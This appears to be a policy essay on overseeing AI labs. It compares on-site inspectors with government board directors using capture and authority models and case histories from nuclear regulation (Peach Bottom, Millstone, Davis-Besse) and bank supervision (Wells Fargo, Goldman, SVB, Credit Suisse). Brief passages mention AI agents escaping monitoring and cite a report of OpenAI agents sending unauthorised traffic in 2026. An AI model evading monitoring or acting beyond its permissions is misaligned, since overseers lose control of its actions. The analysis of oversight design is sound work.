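In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, environmentalists also gain when the legislature is uninformed, because the firm then produces and pollutes less. Their pressure for silence adds to the firm's. A minister who had staked a career on a lab's success might similarly prefer not to hear about a hazard. Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature wants the best for society, which they admit is a simplification. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, they add public hearings where outside watchdogs can challenge an agency that sides with industry. Watchdogs would find it hard to do this at an AI lab if everything the inspector found stayed confidential.

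Economists disagree about how much discretion to give the supervisor. Tirole expects organisations to rely on fixed rules, which leave less room for favours. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that giving the supervisor more discretion can prevent collusion if the collusion harms the organisation and people there have different information. AI inspectors would need some discretion in any case, because nobody can list all the hazards in advance.

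The honesty condition fits a government director less well. A director usually owes the lab confidentiality, so the lab can often get the director's silence towards the public without offering anything in return.

### Capture without a bribe

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an official recognises a problem and then decides whether to report it. Some officials may never recognise the problem, because they have come to see things as the company does. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) tries to explain how this happens. According to ProMarket's summary, regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as part of their own group or as higher in status, and personal ties can have a similar effect.

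All of these could operate at an AI lab. An inspector who can understand a lab's training records has probably studied the same subjects as its engineers, may have friends there, and may admire their work. Paying inspectors more for reports would do little good if they had come to see alarming results as normal. Directors spend less time with the staff, but they sit with successful executives and investors whose good opinion may matter to them.

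Cultural capture is hard to prove. In the 1990s a customer sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed a rule that favoured the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the agency. Although this looks like capture, Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, accepts that the OCC may simply have read the statute that way and that the rule could plausibly have made credit cheaper. Kwak also concedes that data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. A lenient decision is therefore weak evidence of cultural capture, unless outsiders would have judged the same facts more harshly. An AI agency could test for this by having someone who has never worked with the lab review a sample of the inspectors' decisions.

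### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior always has the right to overrule a subordinate. But a superior who doesn't understand the options risks choosing something worse, and so approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes.

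A superior makes a real choice only when informed. Otherwise, an informed subordinate gets their way. If a board knows enough to judge one release in ten, managers effectively decide the other nine, regardless of the company's charter. Overload and urgency, both common at labs, make the superior less likely to be informed. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who wait for the documents before getting involved and then have little choice but to approve the annual report.

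The model assumes that the two sides' goals are similar enough that approval is better than doing nothing. A government that thought a lab's plans were dangerous on average might prefer doing nothing. If its director had a veto, they could use it without knowing much, but this would block safe releases as well as dangerous ones.

An inspector, by contrast, has more real authority than the job formally gives them, because a senior official who has to sign an order but hasn't read the logs will mostly follow the inspector's recommendation.

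Close oversight can also discourage initiative. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding good options if a superior is likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with offences that everyone can recognise beforehand, such as embezzlement, where more checking improves behaviour. AI safety involves both kinds of problem. Switching off a required log resembles embezzlement, so inspectors should check for it relentlessly. But discovering new ways AI agents could escape monitoring takes initiative, and a lab's engineers may not look as hard if every discovery means losing control of their project.

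### Why a warning needs an order behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), picture a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator starts at the base and escalates only if the company won't cooperate. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, apply this to AI labs and stress that the lower steps work only if the company believes the regulator would escalate.

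Suppose an inspector asks a lab to pause some agents, which would cost the lab $20 million. If the lab refuses, there is a probability q that the agency will issue an order costing it $200 million in all. A lab that cares only about money will refuse unless the expected cost of refusing, $200 million × q, is more than $20 million, so q must be above 10%.

Raising the maximum penalty doesn't necessarily deter violations better. A regulator that could only close a lab would hesitate to do it over a missing log, and the lab would know that. Intermediate sanctions make the threat of escalation more believable because the regulator would use them. A legal test that is hard to meet, such as proof that serious harm is *likely*, makes the threat less believable.

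Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 after Switzerland's financial regulator had raised concerns for years. The regulator had used many of its powers but not the strongest, though even those might not have saved the bank.

A government director has few ways to escalate. The director can ask questions, record a dissent or resign, and anything stronger takes a majority vote, which the director usually can't get. A ministry with regulatory powers could add more steps, but much of the director's leverage would then come from the ministry.

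### An illustrative calculation

The chance that an overseer gets a hazard corrected is the chance of seeing it, times the chance of reporting it once seen, times the chance of forcing action once it is reported. For a director, "reporting" means raising the matter with the rest of the board. All the percentages below are invented.

| | See | Report | Force | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspector** | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
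| **Director** | 20% | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| **Director with a veto** | 20% | 80% | 100% | 16% |
| **Director who sees as much as the inspector** | 60% | 80% | 30% | 14% |
| **Director with both** | 60% | 80% | 100% | 48% |
| **Inspector whose agency can rarely act** | 60% | 70% | 10% | 4% |

On these figures, the inspector does over four times as well as the ordinary director. To overtake the inspector, the director would need both a veto and the ability to see as much as the inspector does. A veto alone isn't enough, even on the generous assumption that it always gets the hazard fixed, because the director still misses most hazards. But a fall in the agency's chance of forcing action from 50% to 10% is enough to put the inspector just below the ordinary director. Capture could do the same if it cut the inspector's chance of reporting from 70% to below 16%.

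If the inspector and the ordinary director work independently, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (0.79 × 0.952), or about 25%. Adding the director raises this probability by about four percentage points.

The inspector and the director probably wouldn't succeed or fail independently, though. Both may notice the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones. If the director succeeded only where the inspector already had, the pair would still correct only 21% of hazards. The director's presence could also make managers more guarded with everyone. If that lowered the inspector's chance of seeing a hazard from 60% to 50%, the pair would again correct only about 21%. But if the inspector were allowed to send every report to the director, who could press the board whenever the agency failed to act, the share corrected would rise to about 29%. The rules on sharing information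 could therefore matter as much as whether the government has a director.

The chances of seeing, reporting and forcing action also affect each other. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to supervisors whom the agent rewards for not looking, so capture can make an inspector less likely to see a problem as well as less likely to report it. Giving the inspector more power may also lead a lab to hide more. Raising the chance of forcing action to 100% would double the overall chance to 42% if nothing else changed. If the chances of seeing and reporting both fell to 50% in response, the overall chance would be only 25%.

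The calculation leaves out false alarms, so an overseer who stopped everything would get a perfect score. It also counts every hazard equally, although the worst hazards may be the hardest to see.

These models can show the likely direction of a change's effect but not its size. Adams and Ferreira think it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency either has proof or has nothing, whereas an AI inspector will often have a strange test result that two competent people interpret differently.

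The models of disclosure and collusion also assume that the company knows what it is hiding. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI noticed some of its agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A frank chief executive could not have told the board in May what the engineers didn't yet understand, and an honest inspector would have needed the technical skill to work it out before the engineers did.

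## The record of resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC has stationed inspectors at reactors for almost fifty years, and some of the failures in that time are well documented. Resident inspectors missed one serious problem and observed another without recognising it. In a third case, the agency drafted an order to shut down a reactor but never sent it.

### From visits to residence

Before the programme began, inspectors worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). In June 1974 the government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors moved closer to the plants and covered four sites between them. In *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), Volgenau recommended putting inspectors on site full time. The NRC's commissioners agreed, and the first resident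 inspectors went to 20 sites.

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident slowed the programme at first, because the NRC needed the staff for its response. By the end of September the NRC had 40 residents on site, nine short of its goal. But its post-accident plan called for at least one resident at every site, and by 1981 every operating plant had one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

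### Rules for keeping a distance

NRC's current *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A site should not normally go more than three working days in a row without an inspector. NRC inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, and should avoid a predictable schedule.

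In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit on a resident's stay at one plant from seven years to ten because the agency was struggling to fill the posts (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). A resident who leaves a plant normally can't return to it, though a regional head can make an exception after four years of other assignments. Residents face limits on socialising with plant staff, and federal ethics rules forbid many NRC employees, their spouses and their minor children to own shares in companies that run reactors.

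The agency also checks whether its inspectors are still objective, which NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines as free from both partiality and antagonism towards the company. A manager in the regional office should talk to the residents several times a week, watch each one at work at least once a year, and assess their objectivity in the annual performance review. Residents also spend at least a week a year inspecting another plant, which should help them notice any bad habits that have developed at their own.

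Managers who visit a plant must also ask the company what it thinks of the inspectors. This can expose an inspector who bullies people, but it also gives the company a regular chance to complain about one who is merely demanding. The rules are much vaguer about asking the public for its opinion.

### How a finding gets its grade

When a resident finds that a company has fallen short, the NRC first decides whether the problem is minor. If it is, the resident tells the company, which has to fix it, and the NRC usually leaves it out of the public inspection report. The NRC grades anything more serious green, white, yellow or red. For most reactor equipment, the grade depends on how much the problem raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green. White goes up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red is anything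 higher.

Most findings are green. The Day's *NRC finds inadequate documentation in safety inspection at Millstone* (2012) describes a typical one, about valves with a design weakness at a Connecticut plant. The NRC agreed with the company that the valves would still work in an emergency, but criticised it for assessing them carelessly and documenting the weakness poorly.

A white, yellow or red finding generally brings extra inspections. Residents don't set these grades alone. They can consult risk analysts in the regional office, and managers oversee both the grading and any penalty. This protects a company from an inspector with a grudge, and makes it harder for an inspector who favors the company to hide a serious problem that others know about. But it also means a worried inspector has to persuade people who may never have seen the equipment.

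The NRC's managers must make sure inspectors don't chart minor problems to look for trends. The company is supposed to do that, and inspectors review its work twice a year. The rule keeps inspectors focused on the most important equipment, but it could make them slower to notice small signs that together point to a serious problem.

### Peach Bottom and the night shift

On 31 March 1987 the NRC gave Philadelphia Electric 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Over at least five months, control-room staff had slept on duty or otherwise not paid attention, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Shift managers either knew and condoned it or should have known.

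The resident inspectors could enter the control room at any hour, but they were not there every night, and sleeping operators could wake up when somebody came in. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the problem came to light through a tip. NRC investigators then interviewed plant staff over a weekend and found enough evidence to justify an immediate order to close the plant. The company's managers and quality-assurance staff had also failed to deal with the problem.

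A clue had emerged almost two years earlier. *Report No. 50-278/85-22* (Johnson and Florek, 1985) describes a June 1985 inspection that followed up an apparent case of inattentiveness, which a visiting regional inspector had noticed. An internal NRC inquiry later heard claims, some of them second-hand, that NRC inspectors had socialised with operators or slept in the control room. These claims are too weak to show that the company had captured any inspectors.

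The NRC's main problem at Peach Bottom was a lack of information. It had plenty of leverage and used it as soon as it knew what was happening. It kept the plant shut for two years, proposed a $1.25 million fine, and said it would also fine 33 current or former operators, the first individual operators it had ever penalised.

More night visits might have helped, but inspectors would still have a good chance of missing something similar under today's minimum of 50 hours, which covers less than 1% of the roughly 5,600 night and weekend hours in a year. A worker willing to call the inspector can be more useful than many surprise visits.

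### Millstone and the missing comparison

George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, objected to the way his company refuelled Unit 1 at Millstone. The company moved the whole reactor core into a storage pool, although the plant's safety analysis described moving only part of the core as the normal procedure. A full core gives off more heat, so the pool needs more cooling. In 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC, alleging that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years (NRC, 1996).

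Refuelling is slow and conspicuous, and the resident inspectors could watch it from beginning to end. The NRC's Inspector General, who conducts the agency's internal investigations, concluded that they did not know the relevant parts of the safety analysis well enough to realise that the practice departed from it. They had access to both the pool and the analysis but did not compare them. An inspector at an AI lab could make the same mistake even with access to every log.

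The company had missed it too, or had kept quiet about it. Its engineers had analysed the pool's cooling for several licence applications, and the NRC complained in an enforcement letter that nobody involved had asked whether the analysis matched how refuelling was actually done.

Unloading the full core was not necessarily dangerous. Most plants did it, and the NRC thought it could benefit safety. When the agency surveyed the country's 110 reactors, it found that 15, at nine sites, may have departed from their licence commitments by doing so. A gap in the whole inspection programme is therefore a more likely explanation than capture at Millstone, because resident inspectors at nine sites are unlikely to have all become lenient about the same issue.

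Galatis supplied a detailed knowledge of what the licence allowed, which the resident inspectors lacked. His complaint also brought much wider scrutiny. By spring 1996 all three Millstone reactors were out of service, and Unit 1 never ran again.

### Davis-Besse and the unsent order

In August 2001 the NRC asked plants to check for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid. Plants that had not already done so were to shut down and inspect by 31 December. An NRC official interviewed in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) insisted that this was not a legal requirement. By late autumn only two plants had not inspected, and one was Davis-Besse in Ohio.

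NRC staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the plant running until a refuelling stop at the end of March. The two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February, with extra precautions in the meantime, and the NRC never issued the order.

The inspection found that boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through cracks in the nozzles and eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

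The residents could not see the hole, which was under deposits on the lid in an area that people rarely enter while the reactor is running. But NRC inspectors knew of some of the signs, including boric acid on the lid and filters that kept clogging with rust. They did not understand how serious these signs were, and inspectors at Millstone had likewise failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence they had.

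The second failure was at headquarters, where officials suspected cracks and had the power to stop the reactor. The Inspector General found that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the owner, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. NRC (2003) called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". It argued that preparing an order had been prudent and that the order became unnecessary once FirstEnergy agreed to a February shutdown.

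The dates partly support both sides. The threat of the draft order probably helped, since FirstEnergy shut the reactor down six weeks earlier than it had planned. But the reactor also ran almost seven weeks past the NRC's own deadline. The agency chose to use only part of its leverage. If the Inspector General was right about why, officials at headquarters also failed to stay independent, and limits on how long a resident inspector stays at a plant could not have prevented that.

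An NRC task force made 51 recommendations after the discovery, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

### Counting accidents that did not happen

These cases give a lopsided picture, because problems that inspectors catch early seldom become famous. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), an NRC staff paper, provides the best evidence of everyday success. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings about how plants identified and fixed their own problems. Twelve were serious enough to be rated white. The special teams that visited every two years to review this work found none of the twelve, which all came from other, more routine inspections. This is a good argument for frequent contact over occasional large visits, though the figures don't separate residents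 from regional inspectors.

Green findings reached a low in 2020, which King attributes to the pandemic's disruption of inspections, and then rose again. This also suggests that inspectors find more problems when they can work normally, but it doesn't show that their findings prevented accidents.

In 2010 NRC inspectors concluded that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska could not protect vital equipment against the worst flood it was supposed to withstand. The company strengthened its flood defences, and the next summer the Missouri River surrounded the plant. The inspectors made the plant safer, but nobody can be sure that they prevented an accident, because the river stayed below the worst-case level and the reactor was already shut for refuelling.

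Counts of findings are hard to interpret. A year with few findings could mean that the plant was safe or that the inspector was inattentive. The NRC's regions also used to record very different numbers of green findings, partly because inspectors disagreed about which problems were minor.

Safety at US plants has improved. According to King, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency reactor shutdowns roughly halved. King credits better equipment and maintenance, among other things. Resident inspectors probably contributed, but every operating plant had them, so there are no similar plants without them to compare.

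### Fewer inspections and longer stays

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order directing the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of reactors. In response, NRC staff proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year, and the commissioners approved most of the plan in March 2026.

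The commissioners cut engineering inspections, which look for hidden design flaws, more deeply than the staff had suggested. These inspections had averaged 280 hours a year. King proposed 175 hours a year, but the commissioners chose 175 hours every three years (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). That is about 58 hours a year, a cut of almost 80%. King had also wanted to drop the team inspection of how plants fix their problems, but the commissioners kept a smaller version of it.

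The NRC argues that plants with such good records need less inspection. But the plants achieved those records while the NRC was inspecting them more, so the records can't show how the plants will perform under the new system. King's paper acknowledges the risks, which include missing hidden faults and taking longer to notice early signs of decline. The NRC plans to review the effects by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety gets significantly worse.

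The public will also see fewer findings. Under the new rules, a problem generally must have had an actual effect, such as making a safety system inoperable, to appear in a report as a green finding. If a plant loses some safety margin but the equipment still works, the problem counts as minor. The company must still fix it, but early warnings are often problems of this kind. The NRC's Midwest regional office, which covers Davis-Besse, did not concur with the staff paper. The agency has kept confidential a written objection to the new reporting threshold.

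Residents are taking over some of the work that regional specialists used to do. This has advantages, since residents know their plants best. But fewer outsiders will look at the same equipment, and a resident may stay three years longer than before. If a resident comes to accept bad practices at a plant, others will have fewer chances to notice.

The NRC still has some trouble filling the posts. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although that was better than in previous years. King's paper leaves open whether the next generation of reactors will have resident inspectors.

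## The record of examiners stationed at large banks

The worst failures of resident inspectors at nuclear plants came from missing or misreading a problem. Bank examiners have more often had the evidence in their files, sometimes for years, and done too little about it. The banking cases are therefore most useful for studying the period between when an examiner learns of a problem and when the bank fixes it.

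### How a team works

The Federal Reserve supervises companies through twelve regional banks, and the New York Fed covers much of Wall Street. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with the New York Fed's supervisors and records of how they spent their time. In 2014 the team for each of the largest companies had between 9 and 21 people of its own, plus an average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or faulty financial models.

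The team's leader deals with the company's chief executive and directors. Other members follow its finances, work out how each business line makes money, or look at matters such as governance and pay. They often ask several people at the company the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. They also receive far more internal data than they can study, so they look mainly for changes. That is sensible, but they could overlook a problem that has stayed the same for years.

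If the team has a concern, it can open a formal examination. This starts with a letter to the bank and a memo setting out the questions, and ends with a closing meeting and a written report. Managers review the work at every stage. The team can also do much the same interviews and tests with less paperwork, which is called "enhanced continuous monitoring". Teams often prefer this because it is quicker, though a formal examination has the advantage that managers officially set aside staff time for it.

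Once a year the team proposes ratings for the company's risk management and financial condition, from 1 (the best) to 5. A committee of senior Federal Reserve officials sets the final ratings, usually for all the largest companies at once so that it can compare them. A poor rating can stop a bank from merging or opening branches.

### From the team to the boardroom

Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed sent the largest companies it supervised about 1,340 "matters requiring attention" and 160 of the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention", but it took only about 20 formal enforcement actions. Companies needed 1.4 years on average to resolve an ordinary matter, not counting the half that were still open at the end of the period. At an AI lab, a model could be obsolete before the lab resolved a finding about it.

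Examiners generally address their findings to the bank's board or one of its committees. A government director who received the examiners' letters would have information that the bank's managers had not written, and could ask at the next meeting why nobody had fixed the problem. This only works if the letters reach the board, and at Wells Fargo some important ones did not.

### Deference at the New York Fed

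In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former investment banker, to work out what the institution should learn from the financial crisis. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, Beim interviewed dozens of employees and found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and that managers watered down findings to reach consensus. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of his report, and he refused.

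Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told a Senate subcommittee that he had found a "weak form" of capture at the New York Fed, in which the regulator is too timid to enforce its rules. He had found no evidence that it put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He thought examiners were timid partly because they hoped for jobs at the banks and partly because they needed bankers' cooperation. Banks must hand over data on request, but only the people who made a deal can explain its purpose, and they explain more to examiners they get on with.

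Around 1980, Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, which was starting to trade swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. When officials from the New York Fed came to ask what swaps were, he spent several hours explaining, and they left with only an elementary understanding. AI inspectors would probably have many similar conversations with lab staff.

Beim had recommended hiring experts who would speak up. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

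Many of the recordings concern a deal with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank that was under pressure to show it had enough capital. Goldman would take some shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary, hold them for a few years for a fee of about $40 million, and give them back. The examiners heard about the deal on a Friday afternoon, and it closed that Sunday. Michael Silva, who led the examiners at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". The New York Fed's general counsel had warned him not to claim powers the Fed did not have.

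Segarra pointed out that Goldman might not have made the proper money-laundering checks, which could have given the team firmer grounds to act, but her colleagues ignored the suggestion. They discussed sending a letter that would express concern without requiring anything. One examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. Adams and Ferreira describe much the same trade-off in boardrooms, where a chief executive may tell a tougher board less, but Goldman had a legal duty to answer questions.

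The examiners at Goldman knew about the deal and did not escalate it. Their belief that it was legal made some restraint reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they didn't pursue the one line of inquiry that might have revealed a violation.

The recordings include a 40-minute meeting, a week before Segarra lost her job, in which her boss repeatedly urged her to drop her conclusion that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest. She offered to submit it and then accept being overruled. The recordings don't establish why she lost her job. The New York Fed said it dismissed her for poor performance, some colleagues found her abrasive, and a judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on the merits. Goldman said her concerns were off base, according to WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*. But the bank changed its conflicts policy around the time the recordings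 came out.

### JPMorgan's missing examinations

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if borrowers default. Rivals called the trader who made the bets the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. He worked in the chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified the office as a risk and planned examinations of it in 2008 and 2010, but had carried out neither. Its examiners did not know what the traders were doing. Beim also relays a press account that the New York Fed's own risk specialists were stopped by an official there from investigating the losses. Beim had no direct knowledge of this, and the account is weaker evidence than the two missed examinations.

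### Seven hundred complaints at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo wanted every household it served to have eight of its products. Under pressure to meet sales targets, branch staff opened perhaps as many as 2 million accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank paid $185 million in fines, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*.

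By then the OCC's examiners had known about the complaints for almost seven years. An audit by the Treasury Department's inspector general, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), shows that in December 2009 one of them read an internal bank report listing 521 allegations of sales violations. This was most likely the first clear warning. In January 2010 examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive in charge of the branches, about 700 complaints that staff were gaming the bank's incentive schemes. Tolstedt replied that there were so many because the bank encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated.

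The examiners did not ask for any analysis to support this, according to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). Later that year they linked the complaints to the sales targets and noted that they knew of no risk assessment. They then planned a 66-day review of staff pay for July 2011, but the OCC cut it to 20 days and limited it to how the bank's own auditors covered pay.

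In 2013, the examiners at Wells Fargo checked its branches for unfair practices but didn't test any complaints, partly because they were short of staff. In January 2014, after the Los Angeles Times had reported forged signatures and accounts opened without customers' knowledge, they wrote to the bank that they had found nothing in its pay scheme that would encourage aggressive selling.

The examiners did make one relevant formal demand, in March 2010, for a proper system to manage complaints. They closed it in October 2013, although the bank had not finished the work, and moved the rest into a broader demand due in January 2016. The problem remained when the OCC reviewed the case in 2017.

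The examiners at Wells Fargo knew about the warning signs but did not escalate them, and because they never tested the complaints, they did not learn how big the problem was. They told the Treasury's auditors that they had competing priorities and limited resources, and that they had trusted the bank's explanations because of its solid reputation. From 2015 they also faced obstruction. Wells Fargo later admitted that some leaders of the branch business had played down the sales pressure and the scale of the misconduct during two examinations that year.

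Wells Fargo's directors had even less excuse than the examiners, because they had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales violations were the largest category of internal complaints. The examiners had been getting the same reports since at least early 2010. A government director would also have received them from 2005, but that would have helped only if the director had seen more in the figures than the other directors did.

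In 2015 the OCC finally issued six matters requiring attention on sales practices. It sent one to Tolstedt, whose division had the problem, and five to John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive. It sent none to the full board or to a board committee, which violated its own rules.

As at Peach Bottom and Millstone, people inside the company had tried to raise the alarm. Between March 2012 and September 2016, the OCC's complaints unit passed 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices to its large-bank supervisors. For eight of them, the reviewers found no documents in the supervisors' files. The OCC has since set up a single office to record and track such cases, and its examiners must analyse complaints at least once a year.

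### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The raw number is not very informative on its own. At the end of 2014, the twelve largest companies supervised by the New York Fed had about 710 open matters between them, or almost 60 each, though they were much bigger and more complicated. When examiners issue dozens of demands, it is hard for anyone, including the bank's board, to tell which one concerns a problem that might make the bank fail.

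Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The review put first among the causes the failure of the bank's directors and managers to manage their risks (Federal Reserve Board, 2023). It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find weaknesses, they escalated too slowly and did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

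The reasons they were slow are disputed. Barr partly blamed a policy shift that had made supervision less assertive under Randal Quarles, his predecessor and an appointee of the other party. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls this conclusion among the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. The Federal Reserve's inspector general put more of the blame on the supervisory staff and did not fault the culture under Quarles, according to Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks. The two explanations call for different remedies. If the staff were at fault, better examiners might have saved the bank, but if policy was, even good examiners might have lacked the backing to act.

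### Credit Suisse

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), which reports these figures, also lists nine reprimands, 16 criminal complaints and 14 completed enforcement proceedings against the bank or individuals since 2012.

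FINMA had about six full-time staff working directly on the bank and could call on others with special expertise. It usually met the chair twice a year and the chief executive every quarter, but by 2022 it was seeing them several times a month, and sometimes several times a week. That summer it told the bank to prepare to sell parts of the business and, later, the whole of it.

According to The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023), Credit Suisse's managers repeatedly resisted instructions from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, and asked it to relax the rules instead. They made changes over the years, but the same weaknesses kept coming back. Customers lost confidence after a series of scandals, and in March 2023 the authorities arranged for UBS, its main Swiss rival, to take over the bank.

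By FINMA's account, the examiners in this case escalated, but the bank did not obey them. FINMA also took their findings to the board, discussing its annual assessment letter with the directors, who had the authority to change the bank's strategy and its managers. Bonuses stayed high even in years of large losses. A government director would have read the same letter as the other directors and would have needed their votes to act on it.

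FINMA (2023) concluded that it had used all its legal powers. It could not impose fines or regularly publish its enforcement proceedings, and Switzerland had no system for holding named senior managers responsible for particular risks. FINMA was reviewing its own performance, so it had a reason to blame the law, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think it stopped short of its strongest measures. But since 2013 the law had also obliged FINMA to ease capital requirements for the main bank inside the group, which left that bank weaker.

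### Keeping examiners at a distance

Most remedies for capture in banking try to keep examiners from getting too comfortable with the banks they oversee. The Federal Reserve moves team leaders to another company at least every five years, with occasional extensions, and the New York Fed applies the same limit to the rest of the team. Eisenbach and colleagues found that leaders at its largest companies had stayed for only 2.3 years on average. Such short stays bring in leaders with a new perspective, but a leader may leave before the bank resolves a serious finding. A demand that stays open for years, like the one about complaints at Wells Fargo, could easily be neglected when someone new takes over.

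The New York Fed has also moved its teams out of the banks. For about ten years, team members spent some 90% of their working hours on site, but by 2014 the share had fallen to about 55%. Remote access to the banks' systems had made working on site less necessary, and the New York Fed wanted examiners to share information with each other and think more independently. However, the move does not address the other kind of deference that Beim found, examiners' fear of contradicting their bosses, and it puts them closer to those bosses.

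Supervisors can also examine one issue at several banks at once. This makes it easier to spot a bank that has diverged from the others, and it gives an examiner who has grown fond of one bank less influence over the result. About half of the New York Fed teams' work consisted of such reviews. But they can be slow. The OCC began one on unfair practices in 2011 and did not send Wells Fargo a letter with the results until January 2014. The OCC had planned to look for patterns in customers' complaints, but the letter contained no conclusions about them.

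Examiners might also go easy on banks because they hope to work in the industry later. US law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a paid job at that bank for a year after leaving the government. Beim wants to bar all regulators from working in the industry they regulated for three years after they leave. He suspects that Silva, who left for GE Capital in 2013, had the possibility of such a job in mind. This is only a suspicion, and Silva did not go to Goldman, the company he had been supervising.

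A three-year ban could make it harder to hire examiners with industry experience. Segarra, the kind of examiner Beim wanted, had worked at Citigroup, MBNA and Société Générale, and people like her might refuse a government job that shut them out of their profession for that long. AI researchers might be even harder to recruit, because their skills date quickly and their salaries are very high.

The GAO concluded in 2019 that the OCC could do more to reduce the risk of capture in its large-bank supervision. Some of the easiest improvements are internal to the agency. Beim suggested grading managers' staff on their willingness to disagree. An agency could also let examiners file a finding before anyone senior tries to change it, which is most of what Segarra was asking for.

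### The banks' complaint

Bankers complain that examiners have too much power and too little sense of what matters. They have a point. The Federal Reserve alone decides when to issue a "matter requiring attention", which is a demand that a bank fix a problem, and its authority to do so comes from supervisory practice that it sets out in its own letters. A bank that ignores one of these demands risks a stronger order. Because nearly all of this is confidential, a bank cannot easily find out whether its rivals face the same demands.

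Bankers could cite an example from Silva's team. Before meeting Goldman about the Santander deal, which Silva thought was legal, he told colleagues that he wanted Goldman's executives to leave confused about the regulators' view. "I want to keep them nervous," he said. A company in that position has no rule to follow or decision to appeal.

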